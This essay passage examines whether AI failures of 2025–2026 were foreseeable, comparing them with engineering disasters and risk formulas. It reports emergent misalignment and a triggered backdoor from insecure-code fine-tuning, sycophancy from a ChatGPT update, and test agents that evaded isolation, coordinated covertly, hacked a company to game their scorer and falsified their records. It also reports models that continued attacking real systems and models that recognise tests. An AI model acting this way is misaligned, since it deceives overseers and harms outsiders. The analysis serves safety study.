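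For Artemis III, NASA has changed the Avcoat so that gas can pass through all the blocks evenly. That should remove the cause of the cracking, but the auditors had warned that any design change can bring new risks. Artemis III will stay in low Earth orbit in 2027, and a capsule reenters the atmosphere much more slowly from there than from the Moon. Unless NASA adds another test flight, the first return from the Moon with the new blocks will be Artemis IV in 2028, with astronauts aboard.

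## Whether the AI failures of 2025 and 2026 had known causes

Analysts of rockets and reactors could compare their estimates with thousands of launches or reactor-years. Chatbots and other AI systems built on the same technology have been in wide use for only a few years. None of the failures described here was a catastrophe, so we can't learn from them what would cause one, but we can still ask who knew about each mechanism beforehand. The cases are two laboratory findings that surprised researchers, a bad update to ChatGPT, and security breaches by AI systems under test at two companies.

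All of these failures involve large language models, programs that learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it. Developers first train a model on general text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then train it further to behave in a particular way. Engineers call this second stage fine-tuning when it uses a fairly small set of examples. A model is "aligned" if it acts in line with human intentions and values, and "misaligned" if it does not. In the grades below, the date of design is the date when a developer trained the model or set up the test.

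### Training on insecure code

In early 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, fine-tuned GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT. They used 6,000 programming requests, each followed by code that hackers could exploit. The examples did not label the code as insecure.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the group wanted to know how well models can describe their own behaviour. The fine-tuned model rated the security of its code 15 out of 100 and its own alignment 40. These ratings led the researchers to ask it about other subjects. It praised the Nazis, said that AI should enslave humans, and suggested poison to a user who was tired of her husband. Betley called the discovery "totally accidental".

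The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises their controls. The effect did not appear when they used secure code, or insecure code presented as educational. It therefore seems to have depended on the model giving insecure code to someone who had not asked for it and might not notice.

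In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the user's message. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the model seemed strongly misaligned with the trigger and normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have missed the problem.

### Whether anyone expected the result

People often say they expected a result once they have heard it, so Truthful AI surveyed researchers before publishing its results on emergent misalignment. It asked them to rate how surprising they would find each result on a long list of possible ones, which included the real results. Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) quotes Owain Evans, the group's director, as saying that the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

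This survey is better evidence of surprise than we have for the older cases, since nobody asked bridge engineers in 1938 how likely a deck was to twist apart. It is still limited evidence, because Evans was describing his own group's work, and he called it a "little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. He added that he wasn't aware of any theory that had predicted the result. Some people on Twitter claimed afterwards that they had expected it, but the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Emergent Misalignment* that most of them were misremembering.

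Emergent misalignment fits degree 1 on the five-step scale (unknown to science), though this depends on how specifically one describes the mechanism. Researchers already knew that fine-tuning could stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. A developer worried about that would have asked the fine-tuned model for something dangerous. Betley's group did this by asking for a napalm recipe, and the model refused. The existing knowledge would have led to a test that the model passed, so it was too general to count as knowledge of this mechanism.

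The grade applies only to models trained before the finding came out. A company that fine-tunes a model today without checking for the effect is at degree 2 if it has not read the research and degree 5 if it has.

### Explanations found afterwards

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the change inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder. This tool splits a model's internal activity into "features", many of which correspond to something a person can recognise.

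1. They recorded the model's activity on the same questions before and after fine-tuning, and ranked 2.1 million features by how much they had increased.
2. They took the top 1,000 and strengthened each one in the original model, to find out which made it misbehave.
3. They weakened the most influential features in the fine-tuned models, which then behaved better.
4. They read the texts that activated these features most strongly, to work out what each represented.

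Ten features had a strong effect. The researchers called the most powerful one a "toxic persona", and it was active in every misaligned model they examined. In their account, the model had learned from its original training text how different kinds of characters speak, and the fine-tuning made it act as one of the bad ones.

Evans gives a possible reason why a model would become bad in general and not only at code. A model that has to produce insecure code can fit the examples with a broadly malicious character or with one who is malicious only about programming. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them are

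P(broad | code) / P(narrow | code) = [P(code | broad) / P(code | narrow)] × [P(broad) / P(narrow)].

If both characters are equally likely to write the insecure code, but broadly malicious characters are 100 times as common in the original text, then the broadly malicious character is 100 times as probable. Evans says this is not a full explanation, because neural networks can also learn very specific habits.

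Later work partly supports the idea. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origins of such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes research that found a similar internal pattern in different misaligned models. The researchers argued that the broad solution is more stable than a narrow one and fits the training data better.

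*Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, trained a model on harmless data about aesthetic preferences, and 54 of its 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned. The rate was 4.5% for a model trained on crude toilet preferences. Both rates are similar to those in some studies that used malicious data. Either the villain explanation is incomplete, or the standard test also detects more general damage from fine-tuning.

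*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23 percentage points, but found it uncommon in openly available models trained on insecure code. It cites another team that did not find the effect in one such model. Evans suggests that weaker models may not understand what makes the code harmful. If he is right, tests on a small model could give false reassurance about a larger one.

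Researchers also disagree about how easily developers can repair the damage. Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment with about 200 harmless examples. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. These models passed the standard tests but still gave some misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the insecure-code data.

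Emergent misalignment may already have occurred by accident. Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had trained some internal models to answer every request so that it could measure their dangerous abilities. These models turned out to be somewhat misaligned, which Anthropic had not intended or noticed. But the flaw was in a research tool, and Evans reported no harm from it.

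### Traits passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues, a team that included Evans's group, reported a second strange result, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the original experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

1. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
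2. They throw out every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on what is left.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

A developer who inspected this data for unwanted content would find only numbers. One explanation, from Zur and colleagues, is that a model's outputs are entangled, so making one number more likely also makes some unrelated word more likely. Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to the places where the teacher chose a different number than the student would have, and it disappeared when they left those places out of training.

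Nief and colleagues think that the effect depends heavily on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a model's original table of numbers W₀ unchanged and adds a correction made from two thin tables, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where α sets the strength of the correction and the rank r sets how many adjustable numbers it has. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

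Each experiment used 10,000 lists of numbers. Before training, one small model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the figure was 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect vanished when all of the model's weights were trained. It also mostly vanished when the student's system prompt differed between training and testing.

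They conclude that subliminal learning is fragile, but the effect can be strong. With matching instructions that mentioned ChatGPT, the same model named wolves 98% of the time. Their conclusion also rests on small, open models. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in larger models from OpenAI, which does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Degree 1 is a reasonable grade here too, but more provisional. Nief and colleagues call the result surprising, but they wrote after it was known, so their description is weaker evidence than a survey conducted before publication.

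### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

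A small change in weights can change which answer wins. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give them 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it has 50%, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5. The result flips when the main signal's weight falls below two thirds, so two modest changes could together reverse the result even if neither would do so alone.

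OpenAI admits that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for the model's behaviour discouraged sycophancy. But none of its tests before releasing the update measured it. Most of the tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

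OpenAI's sycophantic update is a degree 4 case, because the company knew about sycophancy but underestimated how much the update would increase it. Degree 5 is also defensible, since the company had no test for this known danger. The mechanism was foreseen in both senses.

The testers' unease was a fairly weak warning, since many updates that turn out fine probably also feel slightly off. The lack of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse, because OpenAI already thought that sycophancy mattered. Shipbuilders, by contrast, had tested steel without a notch because they did not think that notches mattered. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add a test for sycophancy.

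### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models were running as agents, able to take actions on computers as well as write answers. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but some got past these controls, communicated on an unauthorised message board, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained limited private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports no effect on OpenAI customers' data.

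OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR warned that it had not seen all of the activity and had relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read so much material.

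The basic mechanism was reward hacking, an old problem in which an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI points to a well-known example from a decade earlier, in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished the race. The company had already put a lot of work into finding and fixing this kind of behavior.

The tests gave the agents strong reasons to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and some of those were impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among these 198. METR found that the agents had worked out how to get the answers, but expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them. In fact, the scorer made no such check. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

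As reward hacking, the attack is at degree 4. OpenAI knew that its models cheated on tests, but not how far they would go.

### What surprised the investigators

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, lists five things she had got wrong before she saw the records. The first was the scale, as she had imagined a few agents breaking out separately, or one agent with several helpers. She was also surprised by the amount of messaging, the agents' willingness to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, their interest in the scorer, and their attempts to falsify their own records. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it checked.

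Her list is weaker evidence than the survey about insecure code, because she was correcting guesses she had formed from early news reports, not showing that nobody had predicted such behaviour. Her comparison with earlier cases is more useful. She writes that six months earlier, a typical publicly known reward hack involved a single agent that edited a test or found an answer file.

OpenAI says the messaging arose because it had trained some agents to work in teams, and the habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. This resembles emergent misalignment, in that training for one situation changed behaviour in another. That general danger was well known by 2026, so a cautious developer could have listed it as a risk.

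There were also clear precursors. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during a training run. In late May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and also saw some forbidden internet access. In early July, security staff dealt with a related fault and wiped the board without understanding what it was. Testing then resumed. The leaders of that response did not know what the May team had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on.

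The coordination between agents was degree 3 before May, because OpenAI knew that agents could cooperate but thought it had isolated these ones. For the July tests it was degree 4 or 5, because one team had already seen the behaviour, though probably not on this scale. As at Chernobyl, the people who needed this knowledge did not have it.

OpenAI also had protections that it did not use. In its later tests, agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems when they had the instructions and controls around the public ChatGPT. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it had by late August would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. That claim deserves some caution, because by then its staff knew what to look for.

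### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500.

Anthropic had told these models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left a connection open, so they did not have to break out of any isolation. The models mostly treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. One model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real computers before an automatic scanner removed it.

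The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised a real company in all four runs and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that its target was not real, while the newest model stopped. Anthropic finds this mildly encouraging, but notes that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

The open connection is degree 5. Anthropic and its partner both knew why a hacking test needs isolation, but neither checked carefully enough that this one was isolated. Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the newest model, but less so for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic also has an interest in the milder description. When it published its account, it was still discussing an outside review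 with METR.

### Counting the cases

The strict share (degree 1 only) is two in five if both laboratory findings and all three failures outside the laboratory count, and zero if only the latter three count. The broad share among those three is also zero, or one in three if one grades the agents' coordination by what OpenAI knew before May.

Even these small counts rely on a loose definition of a first-generation disaster, because only the GPT-4o update was in regular use. The breaches at Hugging Face and the three other organisations should be counted only if a test that harms outsiders qualifies as a disaster. All five cases also became well known partly because they were strange or alarming, so they provide little evidence about ordinary AI failures.

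Incident databases cover many more cases, but their categories may not match this question. The OECD runs a monitor that labels events as AI incidents or hazards. One entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments and bases its label on the fact that a malfunctioning AI system directly caused unauthorised access. That establishes what happened, but anyone classifying causes as new or repeated would still have to find out what the company knew beforehand. The summary is also AI-generated, and a short summary can easily leave out the difference between an open connection and a model that carries on after recognising a real target.

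METR has asked for investigations that would fill this gap. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants independent researchers to establish whether misbehaviour emerged suddenly or unexpectedly, whether particular training runs had reinforced it, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

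## What the record can say about the risk from AI

The AI failures of 2025 and 2026 are too few for a reliable estimate of what share of failures have unforeseen causes. An estimate of AI risk that allows for mechanisms nobody has listed therefore has to use the share from older technologies. The calculation is simple, but people who know the same history disagree about whether that share applies to AI.

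### Scaling up a listed risk

Suppose that an analyst lists every way in which AI could cause a catastrophe that anyone has thought of, and that the probabilities add up to r. If a share s of the risk comes from causes missing from the list, the listed causes make up only 1 − s of the total, so

total risk = r / (1 − s) = K × r,

where K is the risk ratio from the studies of rockets and reactors. The table works this out for r = 1%, which is only an illustration and not an estimate of the risk from AI.

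| K | Share s | K × r | 1 − (1 − r)^K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 67% | 3% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 80% | 5% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 9.6% |

Multiplying r by K doesn't work for large risks. With r = 30% and K = 5, it gives an impossible 150%. The last column instead treats the missing causes as K − 1 further lists, each carrying the same risk as the first and independent of the others, which gives 83% for the same figures.

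The choice of K matters much more than the choice of formula. The NASA analysts' typical K of 5 covers known dangers that people rated too low as well as dangers missing from the list. Surveys of accidents give smaller factors. Fewer than 10% of the American chemical accidents involved a reaction missing from the published literature, which would raise a 1% estimate to at most 1.1%. Two of Aldrich's nine railroad bridges (22%) failed in ways unforeseen in the broad sense, which would raise it to 1.3%. But these smaller factors are enough only if the analyst has rated every listed danger correctly, and nobody can yet check that for AI.

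Benjamin and colleagues offer guidelines for choosing K before a new system's first use. They suggest about 2 if the developers are under mild time pressure, put safety first and use no significantly new technology. They suggest about 5 for new or stretched technology developed under significant time pressure, where cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety and management tends to be hierarchical. Under extreme pressure, K can reach 10. AI companies compete hard to release new kinds of systems, so 5 looks closer to the right value for them than 2.

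However, the guidelines assume that r comes from a full assessment and is consistent with the record of similar machines long in service. Benjamin and colleagues warn that their factors do not apply to an assessment that deliberately leaves out important sources of risk. An AI company that assesses only cyberattacks and biological weapons can't estimate the total risk by multiplying the result by 5.

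### When the argument itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked on a related problem. Physicists had written reports on whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth and had concluded that the chance was extremely small. Such a report gives the probability of a catastrophe X only if its argument A is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A),

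where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and a flawed argument leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

The flaw can be in the calculations, the model or the background theory. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He left out the heat from radioactive decay because nobody had discovered it yet. A flaw like his is degree 1 on the five-step scale, whereas any careful colleague could find an arithmetic mistake.

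The table compares the two corrections, using the same two one-in-a-thousand chances in the last column.

| Stated risk | With K = 5 | With the formula of Ord and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 200 million | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 1% | 5% | about 1% |

K multiplies every small estimate by the same factor, whereas the formula adds about the same amount to each, which changes a tiny estimate greatly but a large one very little. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* launch, points out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw makes no practical difference to estimates that large.

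But one in a thousand is much too generous for an argument about AI. Ord and colleagues note that one collider analysis needed about 30 steps, and that a collider ran for five years before anyone noticed a significant gap in its safety report. Those arguments rested on well-tested physics, and there is no comparable science of how future AI systems will behave. Suppose that an argument about AI has a 30% chance of a serious flaw, and that a flawed argument leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe. A stated risk of 1% then becomes

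0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%,

the same result as a K of 3.7. The two methods can therefore give similar answers, although the 30% and the 10% are guesses, while K comes at least partly from counts of failures.

### A first attempt with no second chance

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they argue that people who build a superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, with consequences that threaten human survival. Their argument assumes that the builders use "anything remotely like current techniques", a condition quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*.

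Yudkowsky and Soares support their case with engineering disasters, including the loss of space probes, as Adler explains in his review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers can only approximate the Martian atmosphere in tests, and a probe that meets something unexpected on the way down is lost, as seems to have happened to the Mars Polar Lander. Yudkowsky and Soares think controlling a superintelligence would be even harder, because rocket scientists at least have precise engineering to rely on.

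The older record supports them on testing. The shipbuilders' steel tests and de Havilland's cabin test both left out the condition that mattered. The record gives weaker support to the claim that a first attempt will fail. Of the 19 launch systems that Benjamin and colleagues list, most reached orbit on their first flight and 5 failed (26%). With so few systems, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. Several of these rockets inherited parts from earlier ones, so a completely new technology might do worse.

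To get from 26% to near certainty, Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason why AI is much harder to control than a rocket. Their main reason is that nobody knows how to make sure an advanced AI's actions match human interests. They have described this danger in detail and in advance. If they are right about it, the catastrophe would be at degree 4 or 5 for any developer who has read them, and the historical share of unforeseen causes would hardly matter. Someone who already puts the risk from known mechanisms at 90% can add at most 10 percentage points for unknown ones, so that share makes the most difference to people whose estimates are low.

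Doubt about an argument can also lower an estimate. Someone who starts with a 99% estimate of catastrophe, and allows the same 30% chance that the argument is flawed and 10% chance of catastrophe if it is, ends up at about 72%.

Engineering disasters are also a one-sided sample, because they leave out false alarms. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, quotes the book's remark that people have often minimised catastrophic risks, from leaded petrol to Chernobyl. He replies that many predicted catastrophes never happened. His examples include Malthus's population crisis, the Y2K computer bug and Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. Y2K is a doubtful example, because programmers spent years fixing the bug beforehand. Shariatmadari also concedes that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

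### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect people to manage the risks of AI much as they managed those of earlier technologies. For catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They think drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling a superintelligent AI would make things much worse. In slides of the same title, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will take decades and sums up the preparations for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track".

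History supports optimism that technologies eventually become safe more than it supports complacency about the harm they do before then. Boilers and airliners did become safe, but American steamboat explosions killed more than 2,500 people before Congress passed an effective law. Society was resilient in the sense that it could absorb those losses, but it learned from them slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and do not try to quantify probabilities. A median leaves out the worst cases, so someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% can still accept their picture of the most likely future. Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares, but nobody can derive a value of r from their essay.

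*AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, that doesn't show that AI belongs with past technologies. This is logically correct, but gradual effects would still make AI safer, because developers could find a fault while few people depended on the faulty system.

### How far the comparison holds

The strongest reason for caution is that past engineers, such as the builders of the early rockets, learned from failures they could survive. A catastrophe that left nobody able to correct the design would end that learning at the first failure. Developers can still learn a great deal from smaller AI failures if these involve the same mechanisms as the large ones would. Encouragingly, all the main historical cases except Castle Bravo had a precursor, but a mechanism that appears only in much more capable systems might not have one.

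An inherited design, like the Delta rocket's, is a reason to use a lower K. Benjamin and colleagues allow a K of 1 for any system that has been used at least 125 times, or whose equivalent has, if its risk shows signs of having levelled off. AI developers usually build a new model with methods much like those used for the last one. AI systems have also been used a huge number of times. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, puts the number of people who use leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more.

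That experience probably brings K close to 1 for everyday faults in familiar tasks. It helps much less with new abilities, which are hard to predict, as heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* notes in its account of the same review. Effects once too small to matter can become dangerous in a more capable model, as they can in a longer bridge of an accepted type.

People also predicted many of AI's dangers well in advance. Yudkowsky has been warning about them for two decades, and researchers described reward hacking long before the attack on Hugging Face. An analyst who has collected all these warnings can therefore use something close to the strict share. But this share corrects only for dangers missing from the analyst's list, not for known dangers whose probability everybody greatly underestimates, like the foam that destroyed *Columbia*.

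Developers may also fail to test for dangers on the list. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) analysed 210 standard tests of AI safety. Only 33 dealt with behaviour that researchers expect but do not yet fully understand. Five dealt with risks that are known from theory or past cases but that people do not currently look for, and two dealt with entirely unforeseen behaviour. It is hard to write a fixed test for something nobody has thought of, so the last figure is unsurprising. The lack of tests for risks known from theory or past cases is harder to excuse, because those risks are roughly at degree 2 and a developer could find them by reading existing work.

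Multiplying by K can also double count unforeseen failures. It makes sense only if r is a sum over listed scenarios, and many estimates of AI risk are experts' overall judgements. An expert who says 5% may have allowed for failures they can't describe. If the scenarios they can name account for only 2 of the 5 percentage points, they have already applied a K of 2.5. But an overall judgement doesn't always include a sensible allowance for such failures, as the 1982 estimate for the Shuttle showed.

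Finally, an unforeseen cause does not by itself make a disaster larger. Nobody died when the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell, while Chernobyl exploded through a fault that engineers had already measured. Analysts of AI risk choose their scenarios because those scenarios would be catastrophic, so a typical failure missing from the list is probably milder. Let c_L be the chance that a failure from a listed cause becomes a catastrophe, and c_U the same chance for an unlisted cause. The ratio to use for catastrophes is then

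K_cat = 1 + (K − 1) × c_U / c_L.

If K is 5 and unlisted failures are a tenth as likely as listed ones to become catastrophes, K_cat is 1.4, and a 1% risk from listed failures becomes a total risk of 1.4%. But if people have prepared defences only against the dangers they listed, an unlisted one may do more harm, and K_cat would then be higher than K.

### Unlisted hazards in AI safety cases

Some AI developers plan to use safety cases to justify releasing their models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the way AI researchers have adapted the method.

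Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that an AI safety case tends to present a model as safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it at release. An aircraft maker argues from decisions made throughout the design, and a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the evidence. They also find it unclear which hazardous events an AI safety case should cover. They recommend hazard logs, which track each known hazard and can list who is responsible for dealing with it, and a written record of the remaining risk and who accepted it.

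A log like this could have helped at Chernobyl, where people apparently forgot a known fault in the control rods. It is much less useful for a hazard that nobody has noticed, since there is nothing to write down.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) address this gap in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. Their checklist for developers includes an item on unknown unknowns, which is meant to check whether the developer has acknowledged that some risks are inherently unpredictable. The suggested response is to state the limits of the evidence and plan to monitor the system for unforeseen risks. Barrett and colleagues then use the example of AI-enabled cyberattacks to show why monitoring does not fully solve the problem.

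1. Nobody can test a model's ability to carry out a kind of attack that does not exist yet.
2. The developer therefore promises to watch for new kinds of attack after release and to take the model offline if one appears.
3. The monitoring might miss an attack or notice it too late, so someone has to assess that risk.
4. To assess it, they need to know how likely and how harmful the attack would be, which is what they could not find out in the first place.

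Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers could rely more on resilience and argue that a system and its surroundings would withstand a surprise. This is sensible, but developers would then have to prove that resilience, which someone also has to test against surprises.

They also calculate how much confidence a safety case demands. One small part of the cyberattack argument has seven components, all of which have to hold. If they are independent and equally certain, 95% confidence in the whole requires a confidence p in each, where

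p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.3%.

Safety cases often depend on a claim that the developer has identified every relevant hazard. If one of the seven components is such a claim and reviewers are 90% sure of it, confidence in the whole case falls to about 86%, even with the other six at 99.3%. Engineers' lists of hazards have often been incomplete, so 90% would be generous.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked example whose top-level claim sets a target of 1 in 10,000. One of its listed doubts is that nobody has derived this number or assessed how much confidence to place in it. If the target is meant to cover all causes and K is 5, the risks from the listed hazards could total no more than 1 in 50,000. The formula of Ord and colleagues is at least as strict. Even if the listed hazards carried no risk, an argument with a 1%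 chance of a serious flaw would meet the target only if the chance of disaster given such a flaw were below 1%.

### Tests and safeguards in the 2026 International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release tests have become less reliable because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. They conclude that dangerous capabilities could go undetected. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) quotes a similar warning from the previous year's edition, that technical assessments often miss hazards "because test conditions differ from the real world". The conditions in De Havilland's test cabin also differed from those in real use, but a more realistic test could correct the error because aluminium behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. If an AI model can recognise tests, the developer also has to prevent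 it from distinguishing the test from real use.

According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the 2026 review concludes that layers of safeguards will be necessary, along with a society better able to detect and withstand harm. Both can work against hazards that nobody has identified, just as the riveted straps on wartime ships could stop a crack whatever had started it.

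Layers of safeguards help much less if they share a weakness, as the glued joints and straps on the Aloha Airlines 737 did. Three independent safeguards that each miss one danger in ten would together miss one in a thousand. If a shared flaw also makes all three fail at once 2% of the time, they miss about one in fifty. A developer that uses one AI model to monitor a similar one should expect the two to share some flaws.
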